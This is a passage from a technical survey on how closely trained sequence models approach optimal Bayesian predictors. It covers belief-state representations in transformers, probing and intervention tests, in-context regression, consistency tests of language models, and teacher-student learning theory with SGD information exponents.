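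The parts of a source can also influence one another, as when agents respond to each other's actions. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees every action, and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, can keep those beliefs separate forever. The agents affect each other only through actions the observer has seen, so uncertainty about one agent's memory never becomes tied to uncertainty about another's. The paper also proves that any joint process of two sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, though the agents may be too complicated for the description to simplify anything.

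In one experiment, each of several agents passed messages to the next. For five agents, the joint belief has 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs have 40. Most of these dimensions vary little, so it is fairer to compare how many are needed to capture 95% of the variance. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. The networks used far fewer, within one dimension of the number needed for separate beliefs. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, so the optimal belief could no longer be split into separate beliefs and grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks also needed more dimensions, as predicted, but their average of 27, up from 16, did not match the predicted numbers exactly.

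### Does the network use the beliefs?

A regression can find information in activations that the network never uses. The original work on Mess3 did not test for this. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran the first direct test in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same trained network, whose source had an emission parameter of 0.85 and a transition parameter of 0.05. They fitted an ordinary regression and changed the activations so that the regression would read out a different belief, but the network's predictions barely changed.

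The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a strongly varying direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.3, and a barely varying one has variance 10⁻⁸ and covariance 10⁻⁷. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.3 and 10. The second dominates the readout, and changing the readout by 0.1 takes a shift of only 0.01 along it, which is too small to affect the rest of the network. A penalty that makes λ/n equal to 0.001 cuts the second weight to 0.0001 and leaves the first almost unchanged.

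In the Mess3 network, ordinary regression placed 91.5% of its squared weight on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Overfitting does not explain this, because the data included every sequence of up to eight symbols, and the regression also worked on held-out sequences. Regression with a penalty gave a different picture:

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing the belief |
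|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained to change the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The last column compares the network's new predictions with those that the new belief implies. Emneby and colleagues used this comparison to choose the penalty. The directions that worked gave a visibly distorted triangle. This suggests that the network uses something like the belief state, but that the part it uses matches the optimum less closely than the nearly perfect fractal would indicate. The distortion may arise because a transformer's output layer needs the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities, which are a curved function of the belief.

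The result also limits what we can conclude from the dimension counts in the previous experiments. The directions that explain 95% of the variance may leave out low-variance directions that carry a good deal of information, whether or not the network uses it.

Beliefs may be readable even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and recovered their beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Untrained transformers of the same design did about as well, and so did a regression on just the last four tokens. An untrained network mixes its recent inputs at random, and a regression can often undo the mixing. Shai and colleagues (2024) did see recovery improve during training, but they used a different source, Mess3. About 52% of an initial lean toward one hidden state remains after four steps in Mess3,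 compared with about 18% in X's main sources, where the last few tokens are therefore a better guide to the belief.

Interventions gave clearer evidence that X's trained networks used the states. When the symbols revealed the hidden state fairly well, replacing the activations with their average for a chosen state reduced the KL divergence from the correct prediction, from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The effect nearly disappeared when the symbols revealed little about the hidden state.

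Ehrlich and colleagues tested their networks by inserting a belief about one agent taken from a different sequence. In the pair of agents they report most fully, this moved the prediction about 98% of the way from the original to the one implied by the inserted belief, and partial insertions produced intermediate predictions. Such edits did not work well for some processes.

### Pretrained models and natural text

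Language models trained on ordinary text can also predict sequences from artificial sources in their prompts. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those before. After the first 15,000 symbols, a regression recovered the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

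High scores alone are weak evidence here, because sequences with the long-range structure removed also gave high scores for most of the sources. But activations on the real sequences usually contained more information about the beliefs than activations on the simplified ones. In two of the four families of sources, they also contained more than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. For Mess3, as the theory predicts, no linear method could distinguish the beliefs from the next-symbol probabilities. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, a 2026 study of the same kind of task, warns that even success on held-out data does not rule out a regression flexible enough to fit any target, and checks for this by shuffling the beliefs.

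To test whether the model uses the beliefs its activations represent, Balcells and colleagues edited the activations at the last ten positions to replace or shift the belief. They fitted a map from beliefs to activations, whereas the usual regression goes from activations to beliefs. This avoids the kind of edit that made the Mess3 test misleading, along directions in which activations barely vary. In the later layers, the edits moved the model's prediction to the one implied by the new belief, often about as accurately as the unedited model predicts from its own input. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief contains the next-symbol probabilities, and these alone could account for the changed predictions. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions remains unresolved.

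The researchers chose sources that the models predict well, so the results provide little evidence about cases where prediction falls clearly short of the optimum. The results do show that belief-like representations can appear in networks that were not trained on those sources.

Nobody knows the true source of natural text, so there is no known correct belief to compare a network's states with. Shai and colleagues also expect the belief states for natural text to have more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream, in which case a network could store only a compressed version. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) addressed the first problem by adding a known hidden variable to text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction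 had a 5% chance of changing to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the exact belief of an observer who knew the whole process.

A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, represented that belief with an R² of 0.49. Most of this did not depend on learning the ring, since a second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks scored the same on the text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, so the gap probably reflects what the first network had learned about how the variable moves. Jerpelea did not test whether the network used the belief.

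Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an existing language model in which none had been planted. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped related features and found thirteen groups whose activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs over three or more states would.

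Such a shape can also arise when each feature responds to a different context. If a group represents a mixture of states, its position in the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three random groups did. But the comparison set is small. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, there would still be about a 30% chance that all three random ones failed.

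Steering the model toward a corner of a triangle was inconclusive, because the scores for random groups overlapped with those for most real groups. The group with the highest steering score seemed to represent grammatical person. It also passed the prediction test near the corners, but failed it in the interior, where the model would be uncertain between states and a belief should be most useful.

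## How far do trained sequence models fall short of the optimal predictor?

A network's activations can encode an optimal predictor's beliefs even when its predictions are bad, because the network may not use those beliefs well. When researchers know the source of the data, they can measure the quality of the predictions directly.

### Two reference points

If the source is fixed and known, the reference is its entropy rate, which researchers can calculate from its causal states:

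h = −Σ_σ p(σ) Σ_x p(x|σ) log p(x|σ)

Here p(σ) is the share of time the source spends in causal state σ, and p(x|σ) is the probability that it emits x there. A network's excess loss is its average loss per symbol minus h.

Error rates are easier to picture than loss, but they can hide a predictor's failure to track the source's state. Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, use a source called the Even Process, which always emits an even number of 1s between two 0s. In state A, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. A 0 leaves it in A, and a 1 takes it to state B, where it must emit another 1 and return to A. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so its entropy rate is 0.667 bits per symbol, and even the best predictor guesses wrong a third of the time. A predictor that ignores the state and always guesses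 1 has the same error rate, but if it always gives 1 a probability of 2/3, its loss is 0.918 bits per symbol, about 0.25 bits above the entropy rate.

If every sequence comes from a source with new parameters, no predictor can reach the entropy rate immediately, because it first has to learn the parameters. The fair reference is a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) defines regret as the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the parameters, and the gap to Bayes as the network's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's. Only this gap measures the network's shortfall, since the Bayesian predictor also has regret. For a coin of unknown bias, the Bayesian predictor's regret after t tosses is about 0.72/t bits, or 0.007 bits after 100 tosses. This is the λ/n of singular learning theory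 with λ = 1/2, converted to bits.

### Recurrent networks on known sources

Marzen and Crutchfield tested three kinds of model on 1,755 random sources that emit 0s and 1s and have at most four causal states. Two of them, the LSTM and the reservoir computer, are recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. The reservoir computer's internal weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only its output layer. The third and simplest model was a logistic regression on the last few symbols. Each model trained on 2,500 symbols and then predicted the next 2,500.

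| Model | Average shortfall in accuracy | Worst shortfall at the best model size |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Reservoir computer | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | 6.5% | 27.3% |

Some models of a badly chosen size fell as much as 50% short of the optimal predictor. On the Even Process, a single LSTM unit could in principle track the state perfectly. The trained LSTMs came close to the optimum, but some of the other models fell up to about 13% short, which is worse than always guessing 1.

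The training sets were very small, so part of the shortfall may come from a lack of data. Marzen and Crutchfield reply that an existing method, which searches directly for a small state machine that explains the data, finds the right one with far fewer symbols. The data therefore contained enough information. But that method correctly assumes that the source is a small machine, and the networks had no such assumption built in.

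The shortfall was much larger for complicated sources. In *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023) generated random sources with about 240 causal states. Each state's probability of emitting a 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the less likely symbol has an average probability of 1/4 and the best predictor is wrong about 25% of the time. Every kind of network they tested, including LSTMs with 110 units, made about 50% more errors than the best predictor, for an error rate near 37%. Guessing without looking at the past is wrong almost half the time, so the networks achieved only about half of the possible improvement over such guessing.

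Some of this shortfall is unavoidable for models that see only a fixed window of recent symbols. A short window can't identify which of 240 states the source is in, and Marzen and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate for these models that no training could beat. An LSTM has no such window, so its shortfall must come from its size, training or data. The experiment does not separate these causes.

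### Transformers on sources that change with every sequence

Transformers can come much closer to the optimum. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. They then tested both on the same sequences from coins of the first kind. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors.

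Hidden structure was harder for transformers to learn. In one source, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of coordinates that changed independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs was new in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor had a regret of 0.038 bits, and a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs had a regret of 0.124 bits. Two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, slightly worse than the predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits.

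Feder and Urbanke also tested a change of source by taking a transformer trained on pairs with a fixed, known assignment of 64 symbols and then shuffling the symbols. A Bayesian predictor that gives the shuffled assignment no prior probability can never learn it, however long the sequence. The transformer had copied this predictor closely enough to fail in the same way. In one case, the Bayesian predictor's regret after 1,024 symbols was still 2.299 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309.

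*Universal priors* (2026) similarly reports that a transformer trained to estimate unknown parameters came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator on its training distribution. For sequences of other lengths, a tempered posterior described its estimates well. In both papers, however, the models were trained on an unlimited supply of new sources.

### Regression from examples in the prompt

A transformer trained on a limited set of tasks can depart from the Bayesian answer for its own training data. The standard test is in-context linear regression. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights. Each task is a hidden vector w, and each example is a random input x with the label y = w·x plus noise of variance σ². The network sees several examples and predicts the label of the next input.

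Suppose the training data contain only M different tasks, w₁ to w_M, all equally common. The optimal predictor for those data estimates w as a weighted average of the M tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

Researchers call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, but "finite-task predictor" is easier to follow. If tasks instead come from a Gaussian distribution over all vectors, the optimal predictor is ridge regression:

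ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y lists their labels, and I is the identity matrix. Both predictors are exactly Bayesian but have different priors.

For example, let w be a single number, let the training tasks be w = 1 and w = −1, and let σ² be 0.25. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the finite-task predictor puts 98% of its weight on w = 1 and estimates w as 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.4. If the true value is 1, the finite-task predictor is much closer. If the true value is 0.4, ridge regression converges to it with further examples, while the finite-task predictor converges to 1.

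Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression tasks. They drew M tasks from a Gaussian once and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the finite-task predictor and did badly on new tasks. As M increased further, they moved toward ridge regression much faster than the finite-task predictor does.

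With up to 16,384 tasks, training on more sequences per task generally brought the transformer closer to the finite-task predictor. With 32,768 or more, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the finite-task predictor would have had a lower training loss.

The shortfall does not seem to come from the network seeing each task too few times to memorize it. At 32,768 tasks, each one appeared in about 3,900 sequences, and training a smaller network four times as long did not move its threshold. Imprecise memorization does not seem to explain the shortfall either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the finite-task predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, and the transformer still did better than this predictor on new tasks, even when they chose the width of the clouds to suit those tasks.

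Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a broader prior, although the title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian. The result rules out the view that a trained transformer simply uses the distribution of its training tasks as its prior. The effective prior also depends on the network and how it was trained. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it.

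### A general solution that appears and fades

A transformer can also behave like ridge regression for part of its training and then stop. Panwar and colleagues noticed this effect, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later tracked it through the training of two-layer networks with 2.65 million parameters.

| Number of tasks | Path during training |
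|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to the finite-task predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression first, then to the finite-task predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, where it stays |

In the second group, the loss on new tasks fell and later rose again as the networks specialized in their training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. Their Bayesian learner has a posterior over the network's weights, while the two reference predictors have posteriors over tasks. With few tasks, the finite-task solution has a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient than ridge regression, so the posterior over weights always favours it. With more tasks, the finite-task solution has to store them all, which raises its coefficient above that of ridge regression. The posterior then favours ridge regression at first and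 switches to the finite-task solution once there are enough data, like the move from region A to region B in the earlier example. As the number of tasks grows, the difference in loss shrinks and the switch comes later.

The estimated LLCs partly agree with this explanation. The estimate for networks that ended at the finite-task solution rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge phase began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the explanation does not predict. The researchers suspect these networks only partly implement the finite-task predictor.

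The networks that stay at ridge regression are a bigger problem. For any finite number of tasks, the finite-task predictor has a lower loss, so according to the formula the posterior must eventually switch to it. Above the threshold, the transformers never switched. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

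A possible non-Bayesian explanation is that gradient descent learns ridge regression first because it is faster to learn. If so, the timing of the switch should depend on the number of steps, not the number of examples. Raventós and colleagues found that doubling the batch size had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of steps, which favours the Bayesian explanation. This evidence is indirect, because they compared networks at the end of training instead of timing the switch. They also used the largest stable learning rate, so larger batches may have allowed larger steps.

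### Are language models' predictions consistent with Bayes' rule?

Nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers instead test whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. If the data are exchangeable (their order carries no information), a Bayesian predictor must have the martingale property, which means that its forecast stays the same on average if it first generates some of the missing data itself.

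Suppose a coin with a uniform prior on its probability of heads has given seven heads in ten tosses. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. If the predictor generates an eleventh toss, its next forecast is 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, these forecasts again average 0.667. Generated data contain no new information, so a forecast that drifts in one direction on average is inconsistent with Bayesian prediction.

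In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models predict as a Bayesian learner would. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting.

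Small errors accumulate over a long generated sequence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A model can therefore fail on long sequences even if its single predictions are nearly Bayesian. Passing is also weak evidence that a model is Bayesian. A predictor that moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward each new outcome satisfies the property for coin tosses, but it gives recent tosses more weight and so cannot be Bayesian for exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues would detect this with a separate test of whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate. In that test, the uncertainty of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly.

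These models are old, and later work has extended the tests. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to general question answering, where there may be no correct likelihood to compare with. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examine the probabilities that language models assign to hypotheses, checking, for example, whether the probabilities of two outcomes add up to one when exactly one must happen. They also invented a world of fictional proteins in which they can calculate the correct posterior after each experiment.

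Without reasoning, the language models generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that reason before answering calculated exact posteriors in the simpler cases and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they could also approximate posteriors that have no formula. This greatly improves what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show that the network's immediate predictions are Bayesian, because a model that writes a program for Bayes' rule can get the right answer even if its own next-token probabilities would have been wrong.

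### Accurate predictions without the expected structure

A network might predict well because it has learned the process that generates the data, or because it has learned something else that works on those data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tried to distinguish these two cases by training networks further on small new tasks. A network that has learned the true states should treat inputs in the same state alike and separate inputs in different states.

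A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The forces it predicted were inaccurate even for our own solar system, and formulas fitted to them looked nothing like Newton's law. The fitted formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

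Computational mechanics suggests a reason for part of this failure. A small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Two small planets with different masses on the same orbit are in nearly the same causal state, so an optimal predictor of positions gains little by distinguishing them. This explanation fits the poor results for our own solar system less well, because the direction of the force does not depend on the planet's mass.

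In a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the input format also mattered. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions are close together. They used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well a linear readout recovered two kinds of quantity from the activations.

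| Positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

With two positions, the network can work out a velocity and use Newton's law to predict the next position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which is less sensitive to noise. The better predictor was therefore the one that represented the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their readouts also have the weakness described earlier, that a regression can find information in a network that the network may not use.

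In simpler data, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to merge different states that allow the same next moves. They saw this in networks trained on the board game Othello and in networks trained to predict the next move of an agent on a line of five positions. On the line, the networks' top prediction was always legal, but this is a weak test because staying put is legal everywhere. On the new tasks, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike, compared with 0.78 for an LSTM, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

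An optimal predictor has to distinguish such states if they lead to different moves later, as the transformer in the RRXOR experiment did. The two findings are compatible because Vafa and colleagues measured what a network uses when it learns a new task from few examples, while the RRXOR experiment measured what a regression could recover from the activations.

### What a low average loss leaves open

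The average gap between a network and the Bayesian predictor weights each context by how often it occurs. Suppose the average gap is 0.01 bits per token, and all of it comes from one context in a thousand. The gap in those contexts then averages 10 bits, so the network typically gives the right token about a thousandth of the probability that the Bayesian predictor does. A network with the same average gap could behave in almost any way in a context that appears once in a million tokens.

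A low average loss does not limit how far a network's predictions can be from the optimal predictor's on inputs that never occur in training. When there are many training tasks, the finite-task predictor and ridge regression have similar losses on the training data, but they can give very different answers on a new task. Which of the two a transformer resembles depends on the number of tasks, the weight decay, the size of the network and the length of training. Training loss can fall while performance on new tasks gets worse, as happened when Carroll and colleagues' networks stopped behaving like ridge regression.

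A model that matched the optimal predictor exactly could still predict badly, because that predictor is optimal only for its prior. On Feder and Urbanke's shuffled sequences, the exact Bayesian predictor lost about 2.3 bits per symbol and never recovered. They could forecast the transformer's failure because they knew the family of sources and the prior. The true posterior for natural language is unknown, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, so researchers cannot make the same calculation for a language model.

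## Does gradient descent reach the error computed for the optimal learner?

In a teacher-student model, a teacher network of known form generates the labels, so researchers can compare the error that training reaches with the Bayes-optimal error. In several of these models, gradient descent quickly learns part of the task and then stalls, although the data contain enough information to learn the rest.

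### Errors in the typical case

The simplest teacher is linear. It labels an input x, made of d independent Gaussian numbers, with

y = w·x/√d + noise

The entries of w are also Gaussian, and the learner has to infer them from n examples. The optimal learner knows the noise level and how w was drawn, and it averages its predictions over the posterior. Let r = n/d be the number of examples per dimension, Δ the variance of the noise, and e the learner's mean squared error on new inputs, not counting the noise. When d is large, the equations that Barbier and colleagues give for linear learning reduce to

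e² + (r + Δ − 1)e − Δ = 0

With no data, the error is 1. If Δ = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 with one example per dimension, 0.084 with two and 0.032 with four. For a given Δ, the error depends only on r, the ratio of examples to dimensions, so 400 examples in 200 dimensions give the same error as 4,000 in 2,000. This is why physicists keep r fixed as n and d grow.

The formula gives the average error over random teachers and data sets. As d grows, nearly every teacher and data set gives an error close to this average, so physicists call it the typical case. With two examples per dimension, the error in a single run would usually be within about 10% of the average at d = 200 and within about 1% at d = 20,000.

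A typical-case result does not guarantee the error of a particular network, and it can be badly wrong if the teacher or data set has structure that random draws almost never have. A worst-case bound covers every teacher, which usually makes it much looser.

### When the student's units match the teacher's

Barbier and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to teachers with many hidden units. With one hidden layer of K units, the teacher computes

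f(x) = (1/√K) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d)

Here σ is the activation function, wᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of unit i, and vᵢ is its output weight. The student has the same architecture and is given the distributions of the weights and the noise. The width K grows in proportion to d, and n in proportion to d². In a typical simulation with d = 200 and K = 100, the teacher has 20,000 incoming weights, and n/d² = 5 corresponds to 200,000 examples.

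The teacher's function is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For d = 200, a general linear function has 200 coefficients, a quadratic one about 20,000 and a cubic one about 1.35 million. With 200,000 examples, a student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and the quadratic part well, but it cannot estimate every cubic coefficient separately. The cubic and higher parts then act like extra noise. Barbier and colleagues call this regime the universal phase, because the error does not depend on the shape of the distribution that the teacher's incoming weights were drawn from.

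A student can get around the shortage of data by aligning its hidden units with the teacher's, which is called specialization. The teacher's 20,000 weights determine all the parts of its function at once, so an aligned student gets the cubic and higher parts without estimating them one by one. In a typical student drawn from the posterior, the hidden units have almost no overlap with the teacher's below a critical number of examples, and at least some of them match above it.

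In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated that the optimal error drops abruptly at n/d² ≈ 5.54 for ReLU units with equal output weights and a noise variance of 0.1. This transition corresponds to about 125,000 examples for the networks they simulated, which had d = 150. With almost noiseless labels (a variance of 0.0001), the group's later theory predicts the transition at an n/d² of only 0.22.

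The student also needs fewer examples to find a unit with a large output weight, because that unit has a stronger effect on the labels. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) shows that units with larger output weights specialize first. If all the output weights are equal, nearly all the units specialize together. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the units specialize through an endless sequence of small transitions, and with almost noiseless labels the first occurs at n/d² = 0.02.

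With two hidden layers and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specializes before the second. Deeper teachers also need more examples per layer, although the theory for three or more hidden layers covers only specially adjusted activation functions.

### How reliable the predictions are

Most of these results come from the replica method, which physicists trust but which is not a proof. The method requires the average of the logarithm of the posterior's normalizing constant, which is hard to calculate directly. Physicists instead calculate the average of the constant's s-th power for whole numbers s, then let s go to zero as if the formula also held for fractions. Barbier and colleagues also assume that the teacher and students drawn from the posterior have jointly Gaussian outputs on a new input. This assumption held up well in simulations with d = 300.

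Barbier and colleagues could compare their equations with a theorem in one case, a purely quadratic teacher whose hidden layer is narrower than its input. The numerical solution seems to show specialization where the theorem rules it out. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, so the researchers can't tell whether the theory or the numerical solution is wrong.

The simulations agree well with the theory. Most used d between 150 and 200 and sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. When the sampler started at the teacher's own weights, its error closely followed the predicted curve for specialized students. The predictions were also accurate when the inputs were MNIST digits reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, except when there were few examples. A random teacher network still supplied the labels for these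 digits, so only the inputs were realistic, not the task.

Runs that start at the teacher's weights confirm that a specialized solution exists and has the predicted error. A real learner can't start there, so only runs from random weights can show whether it would find that solution.

### Where random starts get stuck

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started from random weights quickly reaches the error of the universal phase and then stops improving. Barbier and colleagues found that when the output weights take only a few values, the time it needs to improve further appears to grow exponentially with d. Adam behaves similarly.

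In one set of experiments, they trained ReLU students with Adam at n/d² = 5, more than twenty times the predicted transition for equal output weights and almost noiseless labels. The predicted errors, not counting the noise, were:

| Learner | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Optimal (specialized) | 0.000011 |
| Best without specializing | 0.012 |
| Adam's plateau | About 0.024 |

The plateau error is about two thousand times the optimal error, but it is still only 0.012, or about 3% of the variance of a ReLU teacher's output. It is this small because the linear and quadratic parts account for most of that output. A student that never specializes can therefore still look successful by ordinary standards.

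Adam's error plateaus at twice the best error possible without specializing. In this setting, the teacher is statistically like another draw from the posterior. If individual draws vary around their average prediction with variance V, the average prediction therefore has an error of V, and a single draw has an error of 2V. An average of s draws has an error of V(1 + 1/s). The same relation seems to hold when the draws come only from the region where the sampler is stuck, so Adam's error matches that of one random draw from that region.

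Results from wider students support this reading. When the teacher had 100 hidden units and the student had 500, Adam reached an error of about 1.2V, which is the error expected for an average of five draws. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide student contains something like five separate solutions and averages them.

So Adam can look like a Bayesian sampler and still miss nearly all of the posterior mass, which at this sample size is concentrated on specialized students. This is a clear exception to the volume hypothesis, because training does not find the solutions that fill most of the weighted volume.

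Adam's resemblance to a sampler is also only approximate. With tanh units, Adam's error plateaued close to V, below the error of a single draw from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached a lower plateau than Adam. Its first layer had specialized and its second had not, while Adam stayed at the error for students with no specialization in either layer. Barbier and colleagues do not know why.

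### Data that are sufficient but hard to use

A task has a statistical-computational gap if some number of examples is enough in principle, but no efficient algorithm can learn from so few. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of d. For teachers with discrete output weights, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can achieve a lower error than that of the universal phase. As a benchmark, they adapted an algorithm that estimates only the linear and quadratic parts. Its error follows the universal curve at every sample size, even well past the transition.

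The evidence that specialization takes exponential time comes from curve fits. Barbier and colleagues recorded how many updates Adam needed to get below three error thresholds at various values of d, after choosing the best batch size for each. For equal output weights at the lowest threshold, an exponential fitted much better than a power law, with a mismatch score (χ²) of 5.6 for the exponential and 32.3 for the power law. For Gaussian output weights, the power law fitted better at that threshold (0.55, against 2.7 for the exponential) but worse at the middle one. They call the Gaussian case inconclusive.

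Whether training time grows with d as a power law or exponentially matters a great deal for larger networks. Suppose that going from d = 100 to d = 200 makes training ten times slower. Going from 200 to 800 would then make it another hundred times slower under a power law, but a million times slower under an exponential. Small simulations can't always distinguish the two.

### The information exponent

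Mathematicians have proved much more about learning a single unit. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyzes a learner that estimates a hidden direction w\* in d dimensions. The learner updates its estimate w with one SGD step per example and uses each example only once. Both vectors have length 1, and the expected loss depends only on their correlation m = w·w\*.

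In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so m starts at about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. How quickly SGD can increase it depends on the shape of the expected loss near m = 0:

loss ≈ constant − c mᵏ

The information exponent is the power k of the first nonzero term. The table gives examples for a learner that uses squared error and has the same activation function as the teacher, with z = w\*·x. The last column omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

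| Teacher's label | First term in the loss | k | Examples needed by one-pass SGD at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | −9m | 1 | About 1,000 |
| z² | −2m² | 2 | About 7,000 |
| z³ − 3z | −6m³ | 3 | About 1 million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | −24m⁴ | 4 | About 1 billion |

For k of 3 or more, the number of training examples needed is about d^(k−1). When d is 1,000, changing the label from z³ to z³ − 3z means gradient descent needs about a thousand times as many examples, although the direction it has to find is the same.

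A rough calculation explains the exponent. The average pull toward w\* is proportional to the slope of the loss, m^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 1,000, it starts at about 0.001. The random pull from a single example is about 1, and averaging over M examples reduces it to about 1/√M. The average pull therefore exceeds the random pull only after about a million examples, or in general about d^(k−1) examples.

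Once m, the correlation with the right direction, is well away from zero, the rest of the learning takes only about d more examples. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, SGD therefore uses about 99.9% of its data to move m away from zero, and the loss barely changes during that time. Ben Arous and colleagues also proved that with many fewer examples, and step sizes in the range their theorem covers, m stays near zero throughout.

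A learner with unlimited computing power needs a number of examples proportional only to d, because the hidden direction consists of d numbers. For k = 3, this learner needs on the order of a thousand examples, while one-pass SGD needs on the order of a million.

### Using the same examples again

Much of this gap disappears if SGD uses each example twice. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that two passes over the same batch let a network become correlated with a much broader class of teachers than the information exponent would allow. Gradient descent on a repeated batch can even outperform one-pass SGD that sees more examples in total.

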